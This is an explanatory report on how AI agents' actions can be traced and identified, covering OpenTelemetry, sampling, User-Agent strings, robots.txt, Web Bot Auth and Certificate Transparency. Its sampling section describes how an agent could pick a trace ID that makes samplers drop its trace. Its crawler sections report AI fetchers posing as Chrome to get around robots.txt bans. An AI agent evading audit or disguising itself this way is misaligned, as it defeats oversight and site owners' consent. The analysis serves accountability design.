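tracestate: rojo=00f067aa0ba902b7,congo=t61rcWkgMzE
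```

Rojo puts its entry on the left and passes Congo's on unchanged, even though Rojo can't interpret it. If the request later reaches Congo again, Congo replaces its old entry and moves it to the front. Each vendor has only one entry, so the header holds the latest position in each system and not the full route. The header can have up to 32 entries. If a program has to shorten it, the program should first remove entries of more than 128 characters and then remove entries from the right, where the oldest ones usually are.

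Syslog's private fields needed translation tables because collectors had to understand them. Tracestate avoids this because only the vendor that wrote an entry has to read it, but an auditor would need to read every vendor's entries.

It's also the wrong place to record whom an agent works for, because W3C forbids personally identifiable information in either header. W3C's *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2025) describes a separate draft, called Baggage, that lets applications attach properties of their own choosing to a request. An application could in principle attach a user's identifier this way, but every company that handles the request would then see it.

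### What made adoption cheap

OpenTelemetry kept the main idea of OpenTracing and separated its API from its SDK. The API is the set of functions that a package calls, for example to start a span, and it does nothing on its own. The SDK records spans and sends them somewhere, and the owner of the finished application decides whether to install it. Package authors can therefore add tracing even though some users don't want it, because the calls add almost no overhead when the SDK isn't installed.

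That only works if using the API never breaks an application. An application may combine dozens of packages, and if two of them needed incompatible versions of the API, the application might not run. Under OpenTelemetry's versioning rules, the API "cannot create a version conflict, ever", and code written for an old version must work with all newer ones. The API and the SDK have separate version numbers, so the SDK can change faster.

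Automatic instrumentation further reduced the work of adding tracing. Sigelman had told The Register that most applications should get traces because they used popular frameworks, much as Google's programs had got them from shared libraries. Maintainers can also build tracing into the software they ship, as the developers of the login system Keycloak did, according to OpenTelemetry's *Keycloak's observability journey* (2026). In October 2026, OpenTelemetry released version 1.0 of a tool that traces running Linux programs without changes to their source code (OpenTelemetry, 2026). It relies mainly on eBPF, a way of running small programs inside the operating system. Such a tool could record that an agent bought a ticket, but it could record the user's approval only if the agent's software put that approval somewhere the tool could find it.

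The third saving came from a common format for sending telemetry, the OpenTelemetry Protocol (OTLP). According to OpenTelemetry, a company changing vendors used to have to replace the old vendor's libraries in its code with the new vendor's. With OTLP, it can mostly just send the same data to a different address.

Vendors had a reason to support the shared standard even though it made it easier for customers to leave. Each of them had been paying to instrument the same databases and web frameworks, and Sigelman had argued in 2016 that they couldn't "instrument the world N times over". Within months of the merger, the monitoring company Datadog offered the project its own tracing libraries, an offer announced in *The Future of Tracing Is Open* (Rabinovitch, 2019). Vendors could still sell storage, dashboards, alerts and analysis, according to Virtualization Review's *OpenTelemetry Pushes Deeper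 into Cloud Observability* (2026). Package authors, vendors and application owners each got something they wanted, and none of them was keeping records for an outsider.

The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), the nonprofit that hosts OpenTelemetry, moved the project to its highest maturity level on 21 May 2026. *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation* (CNCF, 2026) reports more than 12,000 contributors from over 2,800 companies since 2019. In the previous year, developers and their build systems downloaded the JavaScript API more than 1.36 billion times and the Python API more than 1.3 billion times. The announcement lists Alibaba, Anthropic, Bloomberg and Capital One among the users.

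The download counts overstate how widely OpenTelemetry is used, because automated build systems may fetch the same package many times a day, and the API is often installed as part of another package and then does nothing. OpenTelemetry's governance committee provided a better figure before the graduation, reporting that nearly 50% of surveyed companies that use cloud software had adopted the project. That is a lot for a voluntary standard, but it doesn't measure how many of their programs produce traces.

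### Renaming the HTTP attributes

Programs need a common format to exchange telemetry, but they also need to use the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry calls its agreed names and meanings semantic conventions. According to OpenTelemetry (2026), these conventions let unrelated authors instrument different packages and still describe a web request in the same way.

The project's versioning rules divide the life cycle of each type of telemetry, such as traces or metrics, into four stages: development, stable, deprecated and removed. Anything in development may change without much warning. But by the time the conventions for HTTP, the protocol behind web requests, were ready to become stable in 2023, many companies had already built dashboards and alerts on the development names. OpenTelemetry's *HTTP semantic conventions declared stable* announced the new names, which include both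 sample attributes from the Lisbon trip, `server.address` and `http.response.status_code`.

| Old name | New name |
|---|---|
| `http.method` | `http.request.method` |
| `http.status_code` | `http.response.status_code` |
| `http.target` | `url.path` and `url.query` |
| `net.peer.name` (in the client's span) | `server.address` |
| `net.host.name` (in the server's span) | `server.address` |
| `http.client.duration`, in milliseconds | `http.client.request.duration`, in seconds |

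The new names make spans easier to match. Previously, the agent's span and the airline's span used different attributes for the same machine, and an engineer had to know that to match them. Now both use `server.address`. The new names are also closer to those of the Elastic Common Schema, another widely used scheme.

Renaming an attribute could still break alerts. An alert that goes off when `http.status_code` reaches 500, which indicates a server error, stops working once the attribute has a new name. Nobody gets an error message, and the lack of alerts makes the server seem healthy. Honeycomb's *Migrate to Stabilized OpenTelemetry HTTP Semantic Conventions*, a guide from a monitoring vendor, tells customers to check their alerts, saved queries, dashboards, calculated fields and sampling rules.

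OpenTelemetry had planned for this sort of change. Telemetry can carry a schema URL, the web address of a file that lists the renamings between versions, and a collector could use the file to translate old names into new ones. But the files can describe only renamings, not the split of `http.target` into two attributes or the switch from milliseconds to seconds. OpenTelemetry now has a moratorium on relying on such translations for stability. In May 2026 the project accepted a proposal for a second version of the schema format, as Datadog (2026) reported.

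For HTTP, the project instead let the emitter produce both sets of names. OpenTelemetry's *HTTP semantic convention stability migration* sets out how the project's own HTTP instrumentation should handle the change. The user controls it with an environment variable, a setting that a program reads when it starts, called `OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN`:

- If the user doesn't set it, the program keeps sending the old names.
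- With the value `http/dup`, the program sends both, so one span contains `http.status_code` and `http.response.status_code` with the same number.
- With the value `http`, the program sends only the new names.

Honeycomb advises starting with `http/dup`, which sends both the old and new names. The user can then move dashboards and alerts to the new names one by one and switch to `http` when nothing depends on the old ones. Until then, the user pays to send and store some values twice. Maintainers had to keep patching the existing major version for at least six months after it began to send both sets of names, and could drop the old names in the next major version.

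The default matters most here, because an ordinary update changed nothing unless the user opted in. But support was uneven. Honeycomb's compatibility table lists a component for Microsoft's ASP.NET that supported neither the variable nor double output.

Dual emission helps with live dashboards but not with archives. A company that keeps records for six years will have some with the old names, some with the new and some with both, and an auditor has to search for all three. OpenTelemetry's stability guarantee is also narrower than an auditor might expect. It covers the names of attributes, but it covers their values only where there's a fixed list of them. A package may start filling in a stable attribute differently without breaking any rule.

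### Complaints about complexity

The HTTP renaming was one of many changes that users had to adapt to. OpenTelemetry's governance committee spent a year on interviews, surveys and open discussions, and concluded that the project's complexity and instability were hindering adoption. Settings broke between minor versions. Some slowdowns appeared only at large scale, and companies had to coordinate updates across hundreds or thousands of services. Many teams delayed their plans or scaled them back.

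The conventions also caused delay because they have to suit many storage and analysis systems, which makes agreement slow. Many packages remained in pre-release versions because the names they used were still experimental. Outside contributors could either invent names or commit to a long process.

The committee proposed that standard distributions enable only stable components by default. It also wanted "epoch releases", which are tested combinations of components for companies that can't keep up with frequent updates, and an easier way for other organisations to publish their own conventions. These were proposals for discussion, and the committee warned that they would take time.

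Another of the committee's proposals would let a package count as stable even if the names in its output might still change. The reasoning is sensible for operators, who mainly want to know that the software won't crash. But the proposal would poorly serve anyone who keeps the output as evidence, because they most need the data to stay the same.

### Why sampling suits debugging and not auditing

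Most large tracing systems throw away most of their traces. When Dapper recorded every request in a test on Google's search engine, the average response time rose by 16.3%. When it recorded one in 1,024, the effect was too small to measure. The first production version used that rate everywhere.

Sampling traces is usually fine for debugging. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* explains that in a busy system, 1% of traces or fewer can represent the other 99% very accurately. Sigelman and colleagues write that a notable pattern that turns up once in a high-volume service will turn up thousands of times.

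Rare events are different. Suppose that a system keeps each trace with a probability of 1%, independently of the others, and that 50 traces contain a certain fault. The chance that it keeps none of them is

0.99^50 ≈ 0.605,

or about 60%. At Dapper's original rate it would be about 95%. With 1% sampling, a fault has to occur about 300 times before the chance of catching at least one example reaches 95%. Google's engineers ran into this with quieter services, which could miss important events, and moved to a scheme that samples a larger share of the traffic where there is less of it.

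An auditor is even worse off than an engineer. The engineer can use any of the 50 traces, because they all show the same fault. An auditor checking a disputed hotel charge needs the trace of that particular booking, which has only a 1% chance of having been kept, however many similar bookings there were.

The method above is head sampling, where the system decides whether to keep a trace when the trace starts. In tail sampling, it waits until it has most or all of the spans and can then apply rules, such as keeping every trace that contains an error. This is much better for known kinds of failure, although holding all the spans can take dozens or even hundreds of machines. It doesn't help much with misconduct, because the operator writes the rules and because misconduct may not produce an error. If an agent buys a ticket that nobody authorised, the airline's server reports success, so a rule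 based on errors won't match the trace.

Sampling becomes harder to manage when several services choose their own rates. In an example from OpenTelemetry, a front end keeps every trace, a storage service keeps one in 10 and a cache keeps one in 1,000. If they decided independently, only one trace in 10,000 would be complete. In OpenTelemetry's newer method, each service takes the same random number from the trace ID and compares it with its own threshold. A service with a 1% rate keeps only the traces whose number falls in the top 1% of the range. The other services therefore keep every trace that the cache keeps, so one in 1,000 is complete. Each service can also record its threshold in tracestate, so a reader can estimate how many traces each kept one represents.

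This method works among services that cooperate, but an agent could easily exploit it to avoid notice. Because the caller picks the trace ID, the agent could choose one that ends in a row of zeros, and every service using the method at a sampling rate below 100% would discard the trace. One such ID would not prove cheating, since a random ID could end the same way.

OpenTelemetry advises against sampling where regulation forbids dropping data, unless the unsampled data can go to low-cost storage. It suggests that systems producing 1,000 or more traces per second, or about 86 million a day, consider sampling. Few companies' agents produce that many traces, so a deployer could often afford to keep them all.

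## How web crawlers and agents identify themselves

A traceparent header identifies a request but not the program that sent it. Web requests have an older header for that, called User-Agent. The HTTP specification recommends that programs send it but doesn't require it, and nothing checks what they write there. Many web servers copy the header into their access logs. If a booking agent called TripAgent searched an airline's website for flights to Lisbon, the log might contain this line:

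```
203.0.113.7 - - [11/Oct/2026:09:14:07 +0000] "GET /flights?to=LIS HTTP/1.1" 200 5120 "-" "Mozilla/5.0 (compatible; TripAgent/1.0)"
```

The log entry gives the network address, the time, the request, the result and, at the end, the User-Agent. If the program sends no User-Agent, the server typically writes a dash, as in syslog. Almost every browser and many bots start their User-Agent with "Mozilla", including TripAgent, which has no connection to Mozilla.

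### How browsers came to call themselves Mozilla

Mozilla was the code name of Netscape Navigator, the leading browser of the mid-1990s. Unlike many of its rivals, Netscape could divide a page into frames, so some sites read the User-Agent header and sent their better pages only to browsers that identified as Mozilla. Microsoft wanted Internet Explorer to get those pages too, so it had the browser send `Mozilla/1.22 (compatible; MSIE 2.0; Windows 95)`.

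Later browser makers did the same. The developers of Konqueror added "like Gecko", after the engine inside Mozilla's browsers. Apple built Safari on Konqueror's engine and kept the phrase, and Google then put Safari's name into Chrome's string. Chrome on Windows sends something like this:

```
Mozilla/5.0 (Windows NT 10.0; Win64; x64) AppleWebKit/537.36 (KHTML, like Gecko) Chrome/140.0.0.0 Safari/537.36
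```

In Chrome's User-Agent string, only `Chrome/140` identifies the browser. The field was useful for statistics and debugging as long as nothing depended on it. Once sites used it to decide which page to send, a browser that gave its real name could receive a worse page.

The string also helped advertisers track people, because the exact browser version, operating system and phone model together could single out a visitor. Apple froze parts of Safari's string, and Google cut Chrome's down in stages in 2022 and 2023. A computer with Windows 11 now reports `Windows NT 10.0`, and zeros replace the minor version. To get the details, a site has to request them through separate headers called client hints. Chrome adds a made-up browser name to these hints to encourage developers to build sites that accept unfamiliar names.

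Access logs usually leave out client hints unless the site's operator adds them, so most sites' logs became less informative. The change also made impersonation easier, since a bot that copies Chrome's string now has the same string as a very large number of real visitors.

### robots.txt

In 1994 Martijn Koster proposed a way for sites to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone. The site puts a text file called robots.txt at a fixed address, with rules grouped by crawler name:

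```
User-agent: TripAgent
Disallow: /booking/

User-agent: *
Allow: /
```

A site can use its robots.txt file to ask TripAgent to stay out of the booking pages while letting every other crawler go anywhere. The IETF made this protocol a formal standard only in 2022, as RFC 9309, which explains that the rules are not a form of access authorization. They work only if the site knows the crawler's name in advance and the crawler reads the file, looks for its real name and obeys. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) cites an audit that found a rapid rise in such restrictions during 2023 and 2024, with OpenAI's crawlers restricted most often.

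In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) tested whether bots obeyed robots.txt on a busy website at Duke University. They used four versions of the file for two weeks each. The first had almost no restrictions and served as the baseline. The second asked bots to wait 30 seconds between pages, the third allowed most bots into only one folder, and the fourth banned most bots entirely. The table gives the percentage of each bot's behaviour that complied.

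| Bot | Operator | Promised to obey? | 30-second wait | One folder only | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Yes | 48 | 100 | 100 |
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Yes | 63 | 31 | 100 |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | Yes | 91 | 13 | 100 |
| Applebot | Apple | Yes | 84 | 44 | 4 |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | No | 93 | 90 | 20 |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | No | 40 | 0 | 3 |
| HeadlessChrome | Various | Unknown | 4 | 28 | 1 |

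ClaudeBot fetches pages to train models, whereas ChatGPT-User fetches a page because someone has asked ChatGPT a question. HeadlessChrome is Chrome running without a window, which scrapers often use. Average compliance across all categories of bots was 62% for the rule to wait between requests, 31% for the rule on which folders they could visit, and 26% for the full ban on crawling.

These percentages are imperfect measures of compliance. Many bots already left 30 seconds between pages before the rule was introduced. For the full ban, Kim and colleagues measured the share of a bot's requests that went to robots.txt, which is always allowed, so a bot could raise its score by reading the file more often. A bot that read it once and left would not appear in the results, because the team dropped bots with fewer than five visits. OpenAI's two bots scored badly on the folder rule and perfectly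 on the ban, which looks more like slow updating or a misreading of the file than deliberate noncompliance.

The logs also can't be used to distinguish a noncompliant bot from an impostor using its name. During the full ban, 15 of the 47 bots didn't request the file.

### The Perplexity dispute

In August 2025 Cloudflare, which handles about 20% of global web traffic according to PC Gamer, accused the AI search company Perplexity of hiding its crawlers. Cloudflare had set up new websites, banned all bots in robots.txt and asked Perplexity about the contents, and Perplexity's answers contained details from the banned pages. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025), Cloudflare also said that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared bots, a second crawler arrived that identified itself as Chrome on a Mac and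 kept changing its network address. Cloudflare counted 3 to 6 million requests a day from this crawler, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared bots.

Perplexity replied that its agents fetch pages only when a user asks for something, and only the pages needed to answer. It also said that Cloudflare had "confused" it with unrelated traffic from BrowserBase, a cloud browser provider that Perplexity said it used only "occasionally". These quotations appear in *Perplexity stealth crawling cloudflare ai bots report* (thevergetoday.pages.dev). Daring Fireball (2025) points out that the reply doesn't explain the false browser name.

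Cloudflare was not neutral, because a month earlier it had started to block AI crawlers by default and to let sites charge them. Its traffic estimate also depends on its own method of recognising disguised crawlers, which outsiders can't easily check. The test on new websites is better evidence, since the sites would have had few other visitors and Perplexity's answers showed that somebody had fetched the pages for it. But the test can't show how much of the daily traffic was Perplexity's. A User-Agent log can't show this either, because Perplexity and any other BrowserBase customer could send the same string.

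Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT. ChatGPT-User read robots.txt, found the ban and stopped, and no disguised crawler followed.

### Fetching a page for a user

A year later, OpenAI had changed its approach. Between September and November 2026, Chen, Canini and colleagues asked AI search services about pages on two websites they ran (*Fetch, Read, Reuse*, 2026). Each web address contained a tag identifying the service being asked, so they could recognise its requests without trusting the User-Agent.

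Anthropic's fetcher, Claude-User, read robots.txt shortly before its first page request and reused the rules for later ones. ChatGPT-User never requested robots.txt. OpenAI now says in its documentation that "robots.txt rules may not apply" because a person starts these fetches. xAI's fetcher didn't appear to request robots.txt either. It identified itself with the names of ordinary Mac browsers, made a median of six requests per question, and used more than a thousand networks.

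The test websites allowed everything, so the study shows who reads the rules but not who would obey a ban. Still, a fetcher can hardly obey the rules if neither it nor another program acting for it has read them.

OpenAI's argument is reasonable. A browser doesn't read robots.txt when someone clicks a link, and an agent acting for that person arguably shouldn't have to either. But as Chen, Canini and colleagues note, the agent passes the page to software, which may then use the stored copy to answer other people's questions.

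Blocking a company's bot by name may not keep a page from reaching that company's model. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) planted distinctive strings in web pages and traced those that appeared in chatbots' answers back to the visitors that had received them. The strings in Claude's answers had gone to Bravebot, the crawler for another company's search engine.

Most agents don't identify themselves in a way that a site could verify. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of the public documentation of 30 agents, found that only seven publish both a stable User-Agent and the network addresses they use. For 21 of the 30, it found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they are dealing with an AI. Makers of agents for businesses generally leave that disclosure to their customers. These figures describe documentation, so some agents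 may identify themselves even if their makers don't document it.

### Signing a request

Publishing addresses lets a site check a name, but dedicated addresses are expensive, and customers of a cloud provider may share them. Web Bot Auth replaces the address with a digital signature. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), a general method for signing chosen parts of a web request. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe how it works:

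1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and publishes the public one in a directory, a small file at a fixed address on its own website.
2. The agent's software signs each request with the private key. The signature has to cover at least the name of the site it is contacting and the address of the operator's directory.
3. The site fetches the directory, or uses a stored copy, and finds the public key that the request refers to. It then checks the signature and its expiry time.

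TripAgent's request to the airline would carry three extra headers, with the long values shortened here:

```
Signature-Agent: sig="https://tripagent.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig");created=1791710047;expires=1791710107;keyid="poqk...8r0U";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:jdq0...yWBA==:
```

The first header gives the location where the airline can look for the key. The second lists what the signature covers (`@authority` is the airline's domain), when the signature becomes valid and expires (in seconds since 1970), and which key to use. This signature is valid for one minute. The third header contains the signature.

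The airline has to look up the key under that web address. Otherwise an impostor could sign with a key from its own directory, write TripAgent's address in the first header and pass the check. If the directory is unreachable and the airline has no stored key, it should treat the request as unverified, not invalid.

A minimal signature like this one doesn't cover the page, the type of request or the data sent with it, so anyone who sees it can attach it to a different request to the same airline until it expires. Operators can add those parts, but the draft doesn't require them to. If TripAgent's operator later denied buying a seat, the signature would show that the operator's key was used to sign something addressed to the airline, but not that it was used to sign the purchase. An auditor would also need the public key, and because operators are supposed to remove old keys from the directory,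 the airline would have to keep its own copy.

### Where the standard stands

On 23 October 2025, the IETF approved a working group on how web crawlers and agents identify themselves, according to the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, and set April 2026 as the target for finished specifications. The group missed that target, and Meunier and Major's proposal, which became a working group document only on 1 September 2026, is still a draft.

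Companies have begun using Web Bot Auth before its specification is finished, as happened with syslog over TCP. In spring 2026, *web-bot-auth*, a page on the private blog natielimelech-en.pages.dev, listed OpenAI as signing requests, Google as experimenting, and Cloudflare, Amazon's cloud business and the web host Vercel as checking signatures. This is thin evidence of how many requests are signed. Early versions of the specification used a simpler form of the first header, which some programs still send, so the current draft allows sites to accept both forms.

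### What a signature does not show

A valid signature shows that someone holding the operator's key signed the request. Meunier and Major write that it doesn't show "whether the Agent is benign, or whether the request is authorized". The working group's IETF charter rules out authenticating the end user, describing a bot's intentions or tracking its reputation. TripAgent's signature would therefore be valid whether it was booking for Maria or for someone who had stolen her card.

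Two signatures on one request can show who passed it along. In an example in the draft, Alice's agent signs a request and a remote browser signs it again before sending it on. A site could then tell which BrowserBase customer was behind a visit, if the customer chose to sign. The second signature doesn't show that Alice's agent authorised the browser to act for it.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, its own ID, much as each Boeing 747 has its own registration. The ID would lead to information about the instance and the system in general, such as safety certifications, past incidents and whom to contact to shut it down. An airline that received a strange booking could then ask about the session that made it, whereas a Web Bot Auth signature might cover every session the operator runs.

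"IDs for AI Systems" predicts that demand for IDs will come from the parties that deal with AI systems, who could, for instance, insist on an ID before a payment. It suggests that IDs are most justified where a system can have a large effect, such as when it makes financial transactions or contacts people. With Web Bot Auth, an agent can send such an ID in a header that it adds and signs, but nobody has to send one or agree on what it means.

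### Does identification punish the honest?

An agent that gives its name is easy to block. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) measured this blocking on 4,705 popular sites in October 2026. They requested the same pages from a university network with the same software, changing only the User-Agent. They also fetched every page three times as Chrome, and counted a refusal only if all three of those fetches succeeded.

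| Name sent | Sites that refused it |
|---|---|
| Firefox | 0.5% |
| An invented research bot | 5.7% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% |
| Googlebot | 21.6% |
| python-requests, a programming tool | 23.1% |
| ClaudeBot | 27.8% |

In a subsample, 61% of the refusals that a program received under an AI name on the university network disappeared when the same program identified itself as Chrome. Sites rarely announced their refusals, and 88% of the refusals that user-driven fetchers received came from sites whose robots.txt didn't ban those fetchers. Conversely, 62% of the sites that banned such a fetcher in robots.txt served it anyway.

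The apparent advantage of lying in these numbers may be misleading, because every AI name in the test was false and the sites could tell from the network address. The team therefore asked Anthropic's real fetcher to get 180 pages that sites had refused to give its imitation of Claude-User. The fetcher received 77% of them and declined another 14% itself because of robots.txt or another opt-out. Sites blocked only 2%. Most of those sites had evidently refused the imitation because its claim to be Claude was unproven, rather than because they block Claude.

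Chen, Chen and Karray conclude that declaring a name does little harm to companies with their own address ranges but is a liability for everyone else. That is probably too strong, because a small developer with an honest name looks more like their invented research bot, which 5.7% of sites refused, than like a bot falsely claiming to be ChatGPT. However, the refusal rate depends heavily on which company filters a site's traffic. The research bot was refused by 0.9% of sites behind Cloudflare and 32% of sites behind Akamai.

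Signing requests would help OpenAI and Anthropic most, because sites already want to admit their agents, and impostors damage their reputations. It would also save small operators from having to buy IP addresses. But a signature from an unknown domain gives a site no reason to admit the agent, and it lets the site ban that agent much more reliably. An operator that expects a ban does better to leave its requests unsigned and send Chrome's name, and xAI's fetcher already sends browser names.

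A site can also use an agent's name to show it different content, as sites did with Netscape's rivals. This was rare in the October test, but one major news publisher sent a page with a bank's sponsored text to every client that gave an AI name, and not to browsers or Googlebot. An agent that gave its name would have passed on advertising that its user could not see on the site.

### Privacy and market power

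Some IETF participants objected to the whole project. At a November 2025 meeting (minutes in IETF, 2025), Daniel Gillmor gave the example of a Consumer Reports bot that checks what prices anonymous shoppers see. If the bot has to identify itself, the shop can show it different prices. Eric Rescorla defended anonymous browsing in general. Alissa Cooper asked whether a bot's identity was only a poor proxy for its behaviour, which is what site operators care about.

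Gillmor also argued that if disguised crawlers carried on as before, the main effect would be "a fast lane for well-resourced providers". Mark Nottingham, who favoured the work, acknowledged a risk of centralisation, because a reputation takes time to build and newcomers don't have one.

Thibault Meunier, who co-wrote the draft, replied that it also aimed to get bots fair access to the web. The draft states that a missing signature is no evidence of anything, and it advises operators against tying a key to an individual person. But sites, or the companies that filter their traffic, decide how to treat unsigned requests. Cloudflare and Akamai handled traffic for 49% of the sites in the October test and accounted for 75% of the refusals. Meunier works for Cloudflare and his co-author, Major, works for Google, and both companies have a large stake in the outcome. That doesn't make the design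 bad, but a default setting at Cloudflare could make signing compulsory in practice, even if the standard doesn't require it.

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes an alternative in which an organisation called an anchor vets the bot's operator, for example by checking that it is a registered company, and issues an endorsement. The bot then uses a zero-knowledge proof, a way of proving a statement without revealing anything else, to show a site that it has a valid endorsement. In return, the bot gets a credential valid for a limited number of requests. The site learns which anchor vetted the bot but not which bot it is, so it can limit traffic but can't single out a bot that monitors housing advertisements for discrimination or compares prices.

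The working group gave the two proposals 40 minutes each at its July 2026 meeting, according to the IETF's (2026) agenda. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that anonymity prevents a site from blocking one particular bot or auditing its behaviour, and that even the anchor can't link a visit to the operator it vetted. That seems acceptable for a bot that reads public prices. But if an agent bought a plane ticket with someone's card, the airline would need another way to find out who was responsible.

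## Certificate Transparency and the browsers that enforced it

Browsers require every secure website to prove that it controls its domain name, though few websites require an agent to prove who runs it. A website's proof is a certificate, a small file that links its domain name to a public key. A certificate authority checks that the applicant controls the domain and then signs the file. Browsers come with a list of authorities whose signatures they accept. Any authority on the list can normally issue a certificate for any domain, so one careless authority can harm a site that has never dealt with it.

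Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs that record the certificates issued to websites. Google engineers published it as an experiment in 2013, and certificate authorities did not have to take part. Browsers later began to reject certificates that came without evidence of logging, which made logging compulsory in practice for public websites.

### The DigiNotar breach

In June 2011 an intruder broke into the network of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report of the security firm that investigated, identified 531 rogue certificates. One was valid for every subdomain of google.com. For weeks, someone used it to pose as Google and intercept the traffic of about 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran. That estimate is rough because it counts the network addresses from which browsers checked with DigiNotar whether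 the certificate was still valid.

DigiNotar detected the breach on 19 July and revoked the rogue certificates it knew about, but missed the one for Google. According to Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011), the company acknowledged the breach only after someone in Iran described a browser warning on a forum.

The company's logs were little help, because most were on servers the intruder controlled. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found signs of tampering, so a lack of suspicious entries proved nothing. Since nobody could list all the rogue certificates, browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar altogether, which ended its certificate business, as IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* reported. Google would have recognised the false certificate at once, but had nowhere to look for it.

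### Promises and proofs

Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, also known as RFC 6962, set out a public place to look. In the most common arrangement, it works like this:

1. The authority sends a draft of the certificate, called a precertificate, to a log.
2. The log immediately returns a signed promise to add the certificate within a fixed time, usually 24 hours. The technical name is a signed certificate timestamp.
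3. The authority puts the promise into the finished certificate.
4. The browser checks the log's signature on the promise, without contacting the log.
5. The certificate appears in the log, where anyone can read it. An airline can search for certificates in its name that it never requested.

Whoever runs the log could still cheat by altering or removing an entry. To make this detectable, the log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree. It hashes each certificate, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, is left. It then signs the root. With eight certificates the tree looks like this:

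```
                     root
               /              \
          H1234                H5678
         /     \              /     \
      H12       H34        H56       H78
     /   \     /   \      /   \     /   \
    H1   H2   H3   H4    H5   H6   H7   H8
```

To prove that certificate 3 is in the log, the operator supplies the hashes H4, H12 and H5678. The person checking computes H3 from the certificate, combines it with H4 to get H34, combines that with H12 to get H1234, and combines that with H5678 to get a root. If this root matches the signed root, the certificate is in the log.

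Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. For n entries, a proof needs at most

⌈log₂ n⌉ hashes,

which is 3 for 8 entries. A billion is slightly less than 2^30, so a log of that size needs 30 hashes, or 960 bytes at 32 bytes each.

A similar proof shows that the log is append-only, meaning that nobody has changed or removed earlier entries. Suppose an airline saved the root, H1234, when the log held only the first four certificates. Once the log has eight, the operator needs to supply only H5678, and the airline can check that its old root and H5678 together produce the new root. If the operator had altered certificate 2 in the meantime, the check would fail.

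Like signed syslog and hash-chained agent records, the Merkle tree can't reveal an entry that nobody submitted. Certificate Transparency relies on browsers to reject unlogged certificates, so an attacker gains little from using one.

### How it fitted existing software

The certificate format already let issuers add extra fields and mark each one as critical or non-critical. Software that doesn't recognise a critical field must reject the certificate, but it can ignore any other unknown field. Laurie and colleagues put the promise in a non-critical field, so old browsers ignored it and existing web servers could usually send the new certificates without modification. They put a critical "poison" field in the precertificate to stop browsers from accepting it as a real certificate. Syslog and the traceparent header have no such marking, so a sender can't indicate which new fields an old program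 must not ignore.

There were two other ways to deliver the promise. A web server could get it from a log and send it while setting up the connection, with no help from the authority. Or the authority could add it to an OCSP response, a signed statement that a certificate is still valid, and the server would pass that response on. This didn't change the certificate, but it required a change by the authority.

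Most authorities put the promise in the certificate. Google's *Certificate Transparency* explains that site owners then generally had nothing to do. When DeBlasio (2026) announced in *Change to Chrome's CT policy* that Chrome would stop accepting the OCSP method in May 2026, far fewer than one in ten million connections used it. The choice of three methods helped at the start, but the authorities ended up doing most of the work, since they could do it once for all their customers.

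### Five steps of enforcement

Google tightened Chrome's rules over several years. Apple's programme followed, and Spann and Basile (2018) gave its dates in *Apple Program Updates*. Keeler (2025) announced Mozilla's rule in *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*.

| Starting date | Browser | Certificates covered | Result without logging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2015 | Chrome | Extended validation, for which the authority also checks the owner's legal identity | Loss of special status, but no warning |
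| 1 June 2016 | Chrome | New ones from Symantec | Rejection |
| Issued after 30 April 2018 | Chrome | All new public ones | Full-page warning |
| Issued after 15 October 2018 | Apple's | All new public ones | Failed connection |
| February 2025 | Firefox on desktop | All public ones | Error page |

The first rule soon exposed a problem at Symantec, then a large certificate authority. On 14 September 2015, one of its brands issued an extended-validation precertificate for google.com without Google's permission. *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) reports that Google found the precertificate in the logs and learned that it came from an internal test. Symantec then disclosed 23 test certificates it had issued without the domain owners' knowledge.

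That count was far too low. Sleevi (2015), in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, wrote that Google found several more questionable certificates using only the logs and "a few minutes of work". After another audit, Symantec reported 164 more certificates for 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. In response, Google required Symantec to log all its new certificates. Sleevi thought that logging the other types might have exposed the problem sooner.

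The general rule took longer. Google announced it in October 2016 with a target of October 2017, then postponed it by six months. *Certificate Transparency in Chrome* (Sleevi, 2017) explained that other browsers, log operators and companies needed more time. The warnings reached most Chrome users only with version 68. *Certificate Transparency Enforcement in Chrome and CT Day in London* (O'Brien, 2018) gave that version's planned release date as about 24 July. Older certificates kept working until they expired.

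According to Google's announcements, virtually all public authorities had committed to logging by default in time for the 2018 deadline. Hardenize's *Certificate Transparency policies diverge with Apple's update* attributes this to Chrome's market share, which made logging "effectively required" even though authorities had no formal duty to log. Google's announcements don't give the percentage of certificates that authorities logged before and after each step.

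Mistakes had immediate consequences. In April 2021 Apple began requiring three promises instead of two for certificates valid for more than about six months. GlobalSign's *Certificates non-compliant with Apple Certificate Transparency Policy* (2021) describes how the authority learned two days later that it had issued some of these certificates with only two promises, and that connections were failing.

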